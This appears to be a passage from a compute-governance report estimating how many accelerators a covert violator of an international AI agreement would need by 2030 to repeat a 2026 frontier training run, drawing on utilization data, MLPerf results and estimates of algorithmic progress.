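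Two older production runs published enough to make the same comparison:

| Run | Chip | Useful FLOP/s per chip (trillions) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | H100 | 380–430 | 38–43% | 19–22% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | H800 | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 software test, 2026 | GB300 | 1,648 | 66% | 33% |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in BF16, so the 16-bit column gives the right figure for it. DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in FP8. Its figure is calculated from the 2.66 million chip-hours it reported for pretraining on the H800, an export version of the H100 with slower links but the same peak speed. Analysts usually assume that large runs reach 30–50% of peak speed, but that range mostly describes 16-bit training and may be too high when measured against an 8-bit peak.

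Definitions of a useful operation also vary. At the GB300's 6,338 tokens a second, Nvidia's count works out to about 260 billion operations per token. The usual formula of six operations per active parameter gives 222 billion. By that formula, the chip runs at 28% of its FP8 peak.

The GB300 figure is 27% higher than it was three months earlier, when the same chips managed 1,298 trillion operations a second, and all of the improvement came from software. Nvidia's engineers stopped the GPUs from waiting for instructions from CPUs, merged small operations so that intermediate results stayed on the chip, and sent data between chips while they were computing. They also divided the model's layers more evenly, so that no group of chips sat idle while another finished. Utilization in 2030 will depend on years of such work as well as on the chips.

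### What MLPerf shows about new chips

MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a target quality. It is more informative than comparing peak speeds because it includes time lost to waiting and communication, and any harm from low precision. However, the systems' makers and operators tune their entries carefully, and the runs last minutes, which is too short to show much about breakdowns.

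Rubin made its debut in November 2026. Nvidia (2026) compared it with the GB300 at equal numbers of GPUs:

| Test | Type of training | Rubin's gain over GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Pretraining | 2.0× |
| gpt-oss 20B | Pretraining | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretraining | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B | Fine-tuning | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Reinforcement learning | 1.4× |

These gains are all smaller than the 2.3-fold rise in peak dense FP4 throughput and the 3.5-fold rise in FP8. They are close to the 1.5- to 2-fold gain that chuanli11 hypothesized for existing workloads.

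If both chips ran the DeepSeek-V3 test in 8-bit, Rubin's utilization was 57% of the GB300's. Doubling the June figure of 1,648 gives about 3,300 trillion operations a second, or 19% of Rubin's FP8 peak. This estimate is rough because Nvidia may have improved the GB300's software again by November, but it suggests that most of Rubin's extra 8-bit speed is still unused.

Some of the shortfall is temporary. Nvidia says newer software has already shortened Rubin's times on three of the tests, though MLCommons has not verified those reruns. But Rubin would need to become about twice as fast on the same hardware to reach 40%. The GB300 would need a gain of only 21%, less than Nvidia achieved in three months.

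In the previous change of generation, by contrast, training speed rose more than peak FP8 speed. According to Nvidia, the GB300 pretrained Llama 3.1 405B more than four times as fast as the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Its FP8 peak is only 2.5 times the H100's, so the rest of the gain must have come from 4-bit arithmetic or better utilization. Rubin can't repeat the switch to 4-bit, because the GB300 already supports it. Real gains can therefore exceed the ratio of FP8 peaks when a new format becomes usable, and fall well short of it when a chip maker raises arithmetic speed more than everything else.

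The GB200 and GB300 have the same FP8 peak, but Nvidia found the GB300 significantly faster in training because it has more memory and a larger power budget.

### Squeezing three months into one

By the formula, repeating the central reference run at 40% utilization takes about 24,000 Rubins for 90 days or 72,000 for 30 days. Four things make the 30-day run harder than the formula suggests.

Training software processes a batch of text, averages the adjustments calculated from it, and updates the model's parameters before starting the next batch. Nvidia used 25 million tokens per batch in the last stage of pretraining Nemotron 3 Ultra. If the reference run used 50 million for its 160 trillion tokens, it needed 3.2 million updates. Each update can take 2.4 seconds in a 90-day run, but only 0.8 seconds in a 30-day run. In that time, the batch has to pass forwards and backwards through every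 layer.

Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but once a batch is large enough to give an accurate average, adding more text hardly improves the update and mostly wastes compute. Researchers call the size at which this starts to matter the critical batch size. In 2018, OpenAI researchers proposed a simple rule in which the number of updates is proportional to 1 + B_crit/B and the total compute to 1 + B/B_crit, where B is the batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size.

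Suppose a violator wants to cut the number of updates to a third:

| Original batch, relative to the critical size | New batch needed | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.375 | 25% |
| One quarter | 1.5 | 100% |
| One half | No batch is large enough | Not possible |

The penalty therefore depends on how close the original developer already was to the limit, which outsiders don't know. The critical size tends to grow as a model improves, so a very long frontier run probably has more room than a small experiment. But a developer racing to release a model may already have used much of that room.

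The alternative is to keep the batch the same size and spread it over more chips, so that each update takes less time. But each chip then has less arithmetic to do before it must exchange results, which makes it difficult to overlap the exchange with the arithmetic.

In MLPerf results, the efficiency of adding chips varies widely. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubins cut the DeepSeek-V3 test from 16 minutes to about four, an efficiency of 97%. The GB300 did much worse over a wider range, taking 8.03 minutes with 1,024 GPUs and 2.02 minutes with 8,192, so eight times as many chips made training only four times as fast. The two GB300 results come from different MLPerf rounds, and better software in the later one probably makes the loss look somewhat larger than it was. Llama 3.1 405B lost less. It took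 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell GPUs in Nvidia's 2025 results and 7.07 minutes on 8,192 in June 2026, an efficiency of 88%, though newer software may have helped.

The largest entries in November used 10,240 GPUs, far fewer than 72,000. But the tests also involve far less work than a frontier run, so there is too little arithmetic to keep each chip busy at a smaller cluster size. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, which shows that a developer can make such a cluster work, but not how efficiently.

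Breakdowns also become more frequent as a cluster grows. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 24,000 Rubins would stop about every two hours, and one of 72,000 about every 42 minutes. If each stop lasted ten minutes, the 90-day run would lose 7% of its time and the 30-day run 19%. Rubin's failure rate could be better or worse than the H100's, and good software can keep most of a cluster running while engineers replace a part. Meta kept more than 90% of its time productive.

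Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to compress. For each token the model generates, the chip must read the relevant parameters from memory. Rubin can do about 900 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but each parameter takes up one byte and needs only two operations per token. About 450 attempts would therefore have to use the same parameters at once to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. A mixture-of-experts model that activates an eighth of its parameters would need roughly 3,600 attempts in parallel. Each attempt also has its own record of the text so far, which the chip must read separately.

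More chips can generate more attempts at once, but they can't finish a single long attempt much sooner. At 60 tokens a second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 28 minutes. If a developer needed 2,000 rounds of attempts and updates and waited for each round to finish, the generation alone would take 39 days. Developers can reduce the wait by starting new attempts before the last update is ready, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly outdated version. Tasks that involve running programs or other tools add delays that faster accelerators can't remove.

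### Whether fewer, faster chips help

By 2030 a violator could use far fewer chips than today, which removes some of these problems. Finishing the reference run in 30 days would take about 634,000 H100s at 40% utilization. A batch of 50 million tokens would leave fewer than 80 tokens per chip, and at Meta's failure rate the cluster would have a breakdown every five minutes. The 72,000 Rubins would have about 700 tokens per chip and far fewer breakdowns. A cluster of still faster chips would fit into fewer racks, so more of the traffic could stay on the fast links inside each rack.

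But training speed also depends on those links and on memory bandwidth. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed rose 8.8-fold, while the speed of each chip's links to its neighbours rose fourfold and memory bandwidth about sixfold. A Rubin therefore has less than half as much link capacity per operation as an H100. Its low utilization in MLPerf is consistent with this, although new software is probably part of the reason too. If links and memory continue to lag, some of the projected rise in P will not make training faster.

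Faster chips don't ease the limit set by the critical batch size, because the number of updates and the time available for each one stay the same. They also do little to speed up long chains of generated tokens unless memory gets faster too. In the reinforcement learning test, Rubin gained only 1.4-fold over the GB300, though its memory is more than twice as fast.

### Values for the estimate

The central value for utilization is 40% of the FP8 peak. This is higher than any of the measurements above because the reference run's model is larger and the software would be more mature. The GB300 already reaches 33% on a model with 37 billion active parameters. The reference run's model has about 35 times as many, so its multiplications are larger and keep chips busier. A violator in 2030 would also benefit from several more years of software development.

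The most important reason is consistency with the reference run, whose estimated size of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP assumed 40% utilization in 8-bit. If the real figure was 30%, the run was a quarter smaller than estimated, and 30% utilization in 2030 would then give the same number of chips. The number of chips changes only if utilization in 2030 differs from that of the reference run, or if independent evidence establishes the size of the run.

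A reasonable range for utilization is 20% to 50%. The low end is roughly what Rubin achieves now. It also covers a run in which reinforcement learning, at 10% utilization, makes up a fifth of the operations and pulls the average down from 40% to 25%. If larger batches require 25% more compute, effective utilization likewise falls from 40% to 32%. The high end is 1.5 times what the GB300 achieves today, which is ambitious but not absurd for mature hardware. Compared with the central value of 40%, 20% doubles the minimum stock and 50% cuts it by a fifth. A cautious inspector should lean towards 50%.

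Training in 4-bit should be treated as a separate factor of 1.5 on delivered speed, with a range of 1.2 to 1.9, and P should stay at its FP8 value. Doubling P would assume that every part of the run speeds up as much as the 4-bit arithmetic. With a factor of 1.5, the violator needs a third fewer chips, or about a quarter fewer if it trains 13% more to close the loss gap. The central estimate leaves this factor out because a company repeating its own 2026 run would have working 8-bit code and little time to debug a new format.

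## How better training methods shrink the run

A violator in 2030 would want a model with the same abilities as the 2026 one, and would have little reason to repeat the original run exactly. By then, researchers will probably know how to train such a model with less compute. The size of the reduction is very uncertain, because estimates of past progress range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Over four years, those rates would shrink the run by anywhere from 6-fold to 13-million-fold.

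### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute different methods need for the same result. If an old method reaches a certain loss with 10²⁵ FLOP and a new one reaches it with 2.5 × 10²⁴, the new method has a gain of 4. The result can also be a benchmark score, which is a better measure of what a model can do, but most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Gains from better training data are included too, so "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

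Retraining old models at full size would be very expensive, so most studies infer the gain from models that already exist. The usual reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts, such as Wikipedia articles. They fitted a formula that can be written as:

**loss = A / (N × g^t)^α + B / (D × h^t)^β**

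Each year, better methods make a parameter g times as effective as before and a training token h times as effective. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of g × h a year.

In the fit, that compute halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is a 2.7-fold gain each year (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3), which most people round to 3.

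The estimate covers only pretraining and stops in 2023. Developers adopted better methods and bigger computers at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The formula also assumes that all developers in a given year are equally good. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

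### Why later estimates are higher

Newer studies mostly use benchmark scores and find faster progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assumed that capability = k × ln(compute) + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps and b rises as methods improve. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

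The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models in three families. The gain is 4× a year in one family, 5× in another and 20× in the third, and the full range is 1× to 50×.

Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of MIRI's proposed agreement, gives an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several score levels on a benchmark index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The median gain was 16× a year and a weighted average was about 60×. Scher's overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

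This estimate measures how fast followers can reproduce an ability someone else has already reached, using less compute. It is relevant here because a violator trying to match a 2026 model in 2030 would be doing the same thing. It also fits at least one direct comparison. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used about a tenth of the training compute of a larger Qwen model released 7.5 months earlier and outperformed it.

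But the estimate depends heavily on the score level chosen, with a gain of about 2× a year at one level and 30,000× at another. A critic in the comments also pointed out that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The critic still expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold in the following year, fairly close to Scher's 20-fold.

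Part of this rapid progress can't happen again. Epoch AI lists an estimate that, on some benchmarks, the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with roughly ten times the training compute. The reference run already includes that improvement, because practically all frontier models of 2026 are reasoning models.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested old and new methods by training small language models and changing one component at a time. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than half, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten.

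Two changes mattered far more. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer, the 2017 design behind almost all current language models. The other was a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between adding parameters and adding training text.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a factor of 352. The 2022 correction contributes a factor of 3.7 and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the three gives a gain of about 3,400-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year.

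In these results, much of the measured progress came from running the same few inventions on ever larger computers. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with the size of the run, even without new inventions. A violator trying to repeat a fixed 2026 result would benefit only from methods better than those of 2026, because the 2026 developer was already using transformers at that scale.

Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how much the estimated rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, which means no yearly gain.

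If only the gains that do not depend on scale continued, progress would be very slow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates these gains at 0.09 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 9%, which would shrink the run only 1.4-fold by 2030. As a forecast, this is probably too low, because somebody may find another invention as important as the transformer, and it could save the most compute in the very large runs that worry governments. Such progress would come in jumps, which a smooth annual rate describes badly.

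The experiments were very small, and the largest LSTM had only about 20 million parameters. The extrapolation covers more than four orders of magnitude of compute and leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data.

Better data may have reduced the compute needed for training more than better training recipes have. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. These gains overlapped, so together they reduced it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

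Much of the improvement in data came from filtering the same web pages more carefully, which can't go on forever. Strict filtering may also help frontier models less, because it leaves too little text for a run that needs more than 100 trillion tokens. However, Patel and Han tested only public methods and no synthetic data, and some innovations help only in larger runs.

| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Stated uncertainty | Gain over four years |
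|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | Depends on the baseline | 19× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.8–6.3× | 81× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores | 6× | 1–50× | 1,300× |
| Epoch AI | Personal best guess of Anson Ho, an author of both Ho papers | 10× | 2–50× | 10,000× |
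| Scher | Benchmark scores, 2023–2025, and judgement | 20× | 2–200× | 160,000× |

The highest rates can't sensibly be extended for four years. At 20× a year, matching the reference run in 2030 would take about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little to need approval even under MIRI's strict draft. Ho is uneasy about 10× a year because that rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released less than six years earlier, although the two designs have much in common.

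Several sources give rates of 3× to 4×, but they agree less than they appear to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that three such figures measure different things, and that one concerns the cost of running finished models rather than training them.

### Learning from existing models

A developer can save much more by using a model that someone else has trained. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or writes text, and a "student" model learns to imitate it. The teacher's output is cleaner and more relevant than ordinary web text, so the student learns more from each token. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute.

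Producing the text also takes some compute, but not much. Suppose the teacher has 1.3 trillion active parameters, the size estimated for the reference model, and writes 10 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2% of the reference run. If the chips achieved only 10% utilization while generating text and 40% in training, generating the text would take 8% as much chip time as the run. It is unknown whether 10 trillion tokens would be enough to produce a model of frontier quality.

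Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but it doesn't by itself take the student model beyond its teacher. This makes past catch-up rates an unreliable guide to what a violator could do. In Scher's data, the compute needed for a score close to GPT-4's fell about 150-fold between March 2023 and July 2025, but by 2025 developers could learn from models far better than GPT-4. If an agreement froze the frontier in 2026, a violator trying to match the best 2026 model would have no better teacher than that model.

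Even that would require access to a teacher model, and companies can refuse service to customers they distrust. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's employees. However, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes restrictions, modelled on the MIRI draft, that would let people keep running existing models. A violator could then collect a teacher's output after the agreement began, or use text it had saved earlier.

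The other shortcut is to continue training from published weights. The developer then needs compute only for the additional training, so the saving depends on how close the published model is to the target. If a violator somehow had the reference model as it was after pretraining, it would only need to repeat the reinforcement learning. That would save four-fifths of the compute if reinforcement learning made up a fifth of the whole run, and half if it made up half. A weaker published model would need more training, and nobody knows whether that could fully make up for weaker pretraining.

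Anyone who has the finished 2026 weights doesn't need to repeat the run. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and Barnett considers verifying that a developer has deleted every copy an unsolved problem. Keeping chip stocks below the minimum needed for training therefore offers no protection against someone who kept the weights and only wants to run the model.

Savings from distillation and published weights are best treated as separate cases because they depend on what the violator can obtain. Multiplying them by the higher rates in the table would also double-count some gains, since many of the recent models those rates are based on probably learned from stronger ones.

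### Would an agreement slow progress?

Inspectors would enforce the research restrictions in MIRI's draft agreement by interviewing researchers, encouraging whistleblowers and checking that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that efficiency would improve by about 50% a year under such an agreement, instead of threefold. The 50% figure comes from correspondence with the drafters rather than from data.

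A hidden team would probably fall behind, because it could not hire many leading researchers without somebody noticing their absence, and it would lose the steady supply of ideas from open publications and from colleagues who change jobs.

A covert project would also have few chips for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs and much of the rest to find out what worked. Small tests are a poor substitute because many ideas that look good in a small model fail in a large one, and others help only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow both the discovery of better methods and the gains from them.

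AI companies keep many of their best training methods secret, but a former employee could bring several years' worth to a hidden team. A useful method may fit into a few pages of notes or code, so it is much easier to smuggle than a rack of chips. Leaks would probably help most in the first year or two, while the team worked through what companies already knew when the agreement began. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and adds that governments might run secret research programmes at military sites closed to inspectors.

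Automated research could weaken the restrictions further. If AI systems can do the research, it no longer matters much that only a few thousand people have the skills. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that such systems might also get around a shortage of compute, for example by predicting more accurately from small experiments how a method will perform at scale. Data improvements seem especially suited to automated small-scale experiments, since a system can filter a text collection in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best version.

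A rate of 1.5× a year is a reasonable middle assumption, but the true figure could easily be close to 1× for an isolated team, or above 2× for a government programme with leaked methods and capable AI researchers.

### Three reductions by 2030

Compounding the annual rate over four years gives the factor by which to divide C:

| Progress after 2026 | Gain per year | Reduction by 2030 | Compute to match the reference run (FLOP) |
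|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Slowed by an agreement | 1.5× | About 5× | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Continues at the usual estimate | 3× | 81× | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

The first case, in which a company repeats its own run with its old code, is the easiest to defend because it requires no forecast of research. The fivefold reduction depends on an assumption about how well an agreement would work, but it is modest by historical standards. Even the slowest estimate above, from small experiments with public methods, gives a sixfold gain over four years.

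The 81-fold reduction is the least reliable estimate, partly because small errors in the annual rate compound. Using the unrounded 2.7× instead of 3× lowers it to about 52×, and the 2024 study's 95% interval gives a range of 10× to 1,600×. The estimate also extends a pre-2024 trend to a run far larger than any in the data. That trend comes from years when compute was growing rapidly and researchers published freely, and an agreement would try to end both. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that they had not directly observed gains as large as their long-run trend implies.

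If the 81-fold reduction were right, a developer in 2030 could match the best model of 2026 with less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Scher's figures for GPT-4 suggest that such a reduction is possible when much stronger teacher models are available, so an inspector shouldn't dismiss the estimate, though it works better as a stress test than as a central estimate.

The fivefold case also assumes that an agreement takes effect almost immediately. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year until the end of 2028 and 1.5-fold a year after that, the reduction by the end of 2030 would be about twentyfold.

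## Calculating the 2030 stock and testing its assumptions

About 24,000 of the top accelerators expected in 2030 could repeat the 2026 reference run in four weeks. This estimate uses the earlier sections' central values of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the run, a dense FP8 speed of 56 petaFLOP/s per package and 40% utilization. Other plausible inputs give counts from about 9,000 to 63,000. The count can drop to a few hundred if the violator aims to match the 2026 model with better methods, or rise to almost two million if it aims to catch up with the 2030 frontier.

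### The central case

Four weeks contain 2.42 million seconds. In that time, one package running at 40% of 56 petaFLOP/s completes 5.42 × 10²² useful operations. Dividing 1.3 × 10²⁷ by this gives 23,990 packages, though the inputs are far too imprecise to justify that many digits. With 60 petaFLOP/s, the other estimate for the central chip, the result is about 22,000.

A hidden stock in 2030 could also consist of older chips, so the table repeats the calculation for several generations:

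| Chip | FP8 speed (petaFLOP/s) | H100e per package | Packages needed | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.98 | 1 | 679,000 | 679,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 5 | 2.5 | 269,000 | 537,000 |
| Rubin | 17.5 | 8.8 | 77,000 | 154,000 |
| Rubin Ultra, four dies | 35 | 17.7 | 38,000 | 154,000 |
| Central 2030 package | 56 | 28.3 | 24,000 | 96,000 |

The Rubin Ultra row assumes Nvidia's original design, which has four dies per package. About 270 of the planned 144-package racks could finish the run in four weeks. If Nvidia has switched to two dies per package, as Tom's Hardware reported, a violator would need 77,000 packages, but the total would still be 154,000 dies.

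If Rubin achieved the fourfold saving over Blackwell that NVIDIA projects, the figure in its row would fall from 77,000 to 67,000, a small difference by the standards of this calculation.

It is also possible to check the central result without knowing the utilization. If the original run and its repetition have the same utilization, it cancels out, and the number of chips depends only on how much faster each chip is and how much shorter the run is:

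**chips in 2030 = chips in 2026 × (old speed / new speed) × (old duration / new duration)**

Suppose that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GB200s. Repeating the run in four weeks would take about 19,000 central packages if the original took 60 days, and about 29,000 if it took 90. The result of 24,000 is in the middle of this range, which is based on a reported number of chips and a guess about the duration. The check still assumes that OpenAI trained in 8-bit, and "more than 100,000" could mean considerably more.

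A longer deadline or a smaller run reduces all the counts in proportion. The smaller run below is the low case, about the size of Grok 4:

| Run size (FLOP) | Time allowed | H100e | Rubins | Four-die Rubin Ultras | Central 2030 packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 4 weeks | 679,000 | 77,000 | 38,000 | 24,000 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8 weeks | 339,000 | 38,000 | 19,000 | 12,000 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 13 weeks | 209,000 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 7,400 |
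| 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 weeks | 261,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 9,200 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 8 weeks | 131,000 | 15,000 | 7,400 | 4,600 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 13 weeks | 80,000 | 9,100 | 4,500 | 2,800 |

The reference run probably took about thirteen weeks, and a violator who expected nobody to notice could take longer. About 2,600 central packages would be enough to repeat the run in 8.6 months, which Epoch AI estimates is the longest worthwhile run.

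### Packages and H100-equivalents

Every row of the first table adds up to 679,000 H100e. An H100e is a fixed amount of 8-bit peak speed, so the run needs the same total whichever chips provide it. Using faster chips reduces the number of chips that inspectors have to find, but not this total. It is a little under half the capacity of the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million H100e.

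Both numbers are useful to a verifier. Inspectors who search buildings or check shipments need a count of physical chips. The stock would fill about 85,000 eight-chip servers if it were made up of H100s, or about 330 racks of 72 if it were made up of the central 2030 packages. Analysts who compare factory output with countries' declarations can use H100e to add up different chips. If inspectors could not account for 20,000 Rubins and 100,000 H100s, the gap would be 277,000 H100e, or 41% of the central stock. Those chips could finish the run in just under ten weeks if their owner could make such different machines work together efficiently.

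A limit written as a number of chips goes out of date quickly. Ten thousand undeclared accelerators would be 1.5% of the required stock if they were H100s and 42% if they were central 2030 packages. A limit written in H100e would keep its meaning as long as developers train in 8-bit.

From the H100 to Rubin, the number of packages needed for the run falls ninefold, while the power needed falls about fivefold, from about 990 MW to about 190 MW. Blackwells would need about 560 MW, assuming the 2.09 kilowatts per GB200 that Epoch AI uses.

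The figure of 679,000 H100e assumes that every generation reaches 40% utilization. If Rubin stayed at the 19% that its first MLPerf results suggest, the run would take 162,000 packages, or 1.4 million H100e. An estimate in H100e is more stable than a chip count, but it still depends on the utilization the chips reach in practice.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest at their central values. The counts are for central 2030 packages, except where the changed input is the chip's speed.

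| Assumption | Central value | Change that lowers the count | Change that raises the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run size | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP: 9,200 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP: 48,000 |
| Time allowed | 4 weeks | 13 weeks: 7,400 | 2 weeks: 48,000 |
| Chip speed | 56 petaFLOP/s | 115 petaFLOP/s: 12,000 | 35 petaFLOP/s: 38,000 |
| Utilization | 40% | 50%: 19,000 | 20%: 48,000 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 4-bit at twice the speed: 12,000 | None |

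Because the formula divides by chip speed (P), overestimating the speed changes the count more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the 2030 package is 20 petaFLOP/s slower than expected, the count rises by about 13,000, but if it is 20 petaFLOP/s faster, the count falls by only about 6,000.

Nvidia's roadmap does little to narrow the range. Jon Peddie Research notes that Feynman, due in 2028, will be Nvidia's first design with stacked GPU dies, so no earlier Nvidia product shows how much speed stacking adds. The Next Platform expects an improved version, Feynman Ultra, but Jensen Huang did not mention it when he presented the roadmap in March 2026. If Feynman Ultra ships in 2029, it will probably be the fastest Nvidia chip available in bulk in 2030.

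A narrower range is defensible, since the two historical trends give 31,000 and 19,000 packages with only three years of growth after Rubin. The wider range allows for stacking that fails or works much better than expected. If progress stopped at Rubin, the count would be 77,000.

**Number format.** The minimum for 4-bit training is 12,000 chips, but a real run would probably need more. With a more realistic speed-up of 1.5 times, it would need 16,000, or 18,000 if the violator trains 13% longer to make up for the lost precision.

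The central run covers only pretraining. Adding reinforcement learning changes both the run size and the utilization, and can raise the chip count a lot. If reinforcement learning makes up a fifth of all operations and gets only 10% utilization, the count doubles to 48,000. If it makes up half at the same utilization, the count is 120,000. An inspector who leaves out reinforcement learning is therefore being cautious, because a violator would need a larger stock than estimated, unless they already have a model trained with reinforcement learning and can reuse part of the work.

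Governments have some control over how much time a violator has to finish a run. If they can stop a run after 4 weeks instead of 13, the violator has to hide 3.25 times as many chips. That is about the ratio between the counts for the slow and fast chips, and a faster response doesn't depend on what Nvidia builds. The benefit is probably somewhat larger than the formula implies, because compressing a run wastes some computing time. If larger batches required 25% more compute, the four-week count would be 30,000.

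### The effect of better training methods

Better methods reduce the operations needed to match the reference model, and therefore the H100e needed. If efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year for four years, a violator could match the model with about 4,700 central packages, or 134,000 H100e. At threefold a year, about 300 packages, or 8,400 H100e, would be enough. If efficiency improves threefold a year until the end of 2028 and 1.5-fold a year after that, the violator would need about 1,200 packages.

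The figure of 300 is very sensitive to the annual rate, for which Epoch AI uses an interval of twofold to sixfold. Over four years, a twofold rate gives 1,500 packages and a sixfold rate gives 19, before accounting for uncertainty about the chips or the original run. Neither number is reliable enough to plan inspections around without much better evidence.

A stock of 300 packages is also small enough that memory might become the limiting factor. While a model trains, the chips have to hold its parameters, the latest adjustments to them, a more precise master copy and, with the most common training method, two running averages for each parameter. This typically takes 16 bytes per parameter, so the reference model, with about 10 trillion parameters, would need 160 terabytes, plus room for intermediate results.

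| Package | Memory per package | Memory in 300 packages | Packages needed to hold 160 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 288 GB | 86 terabytes | 560 |
| Rubin Ultra, reduced memory | 768 GB | 230 terabytes | 210 |
| Rubin Ultra, original plan | 1,024 GB | 307 terabytes | 160 |

The reduced figure for Rubin Ultra comes from Wccftech, which reports that Nvidia gave up on stacks of 16 memory dies because suppliers could not make enough usable ones. According to the report, Nvidia will use stacks of 12 instead. A two-die package with half as many stacks would hold 384 GB, and 300 of them would hold 115 terabytes, too little for the reference model. The central 2030 package would presumably have more memory, but Nvidia has not published a figure.

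However, a violator with such good methods would probably not need a model of 10 trillion parameters. The threefold rate reduces the run to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The best model for that compute would have about 150 billion active parameters and 1.2 trillion in total, using the ratios assumed for the reference run (120 tokens per active parameter, and an eighth of the parameters active). It would need about 19 terabytes, less than a quarter of the memory in 300 Rubins. So memory does not rule out the smallest result unless future methods save compute by using models with many more inactive parameters. That is possible, since developers have already moved in that direction.

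### Larger and smaller targets

Matching the 2030 frontier would take many more chips than repeating a 2026 run. If that year's frontier run takes 10²⁹ FLOP, as the electricity-based forecast suggests, a violator would need about 1.8 million central packages to match it in four weeks. That is 52 million H100e, or about four times the 13 million that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. With 13 weeks, the violator would need about 570,000 packages. If compute instead kept growing fivefold a year, the frontier run would take about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and matching it in four weeks would require 15 million packages.

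Breaking a strict limit is far easier. Just 19 central packages could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement in four weeks. They would have the capacity of about 540 H100s and fill just over a quarter of a rack, so an agreement with such a low limit would need other ways to detect small runs.

### How the errors combine

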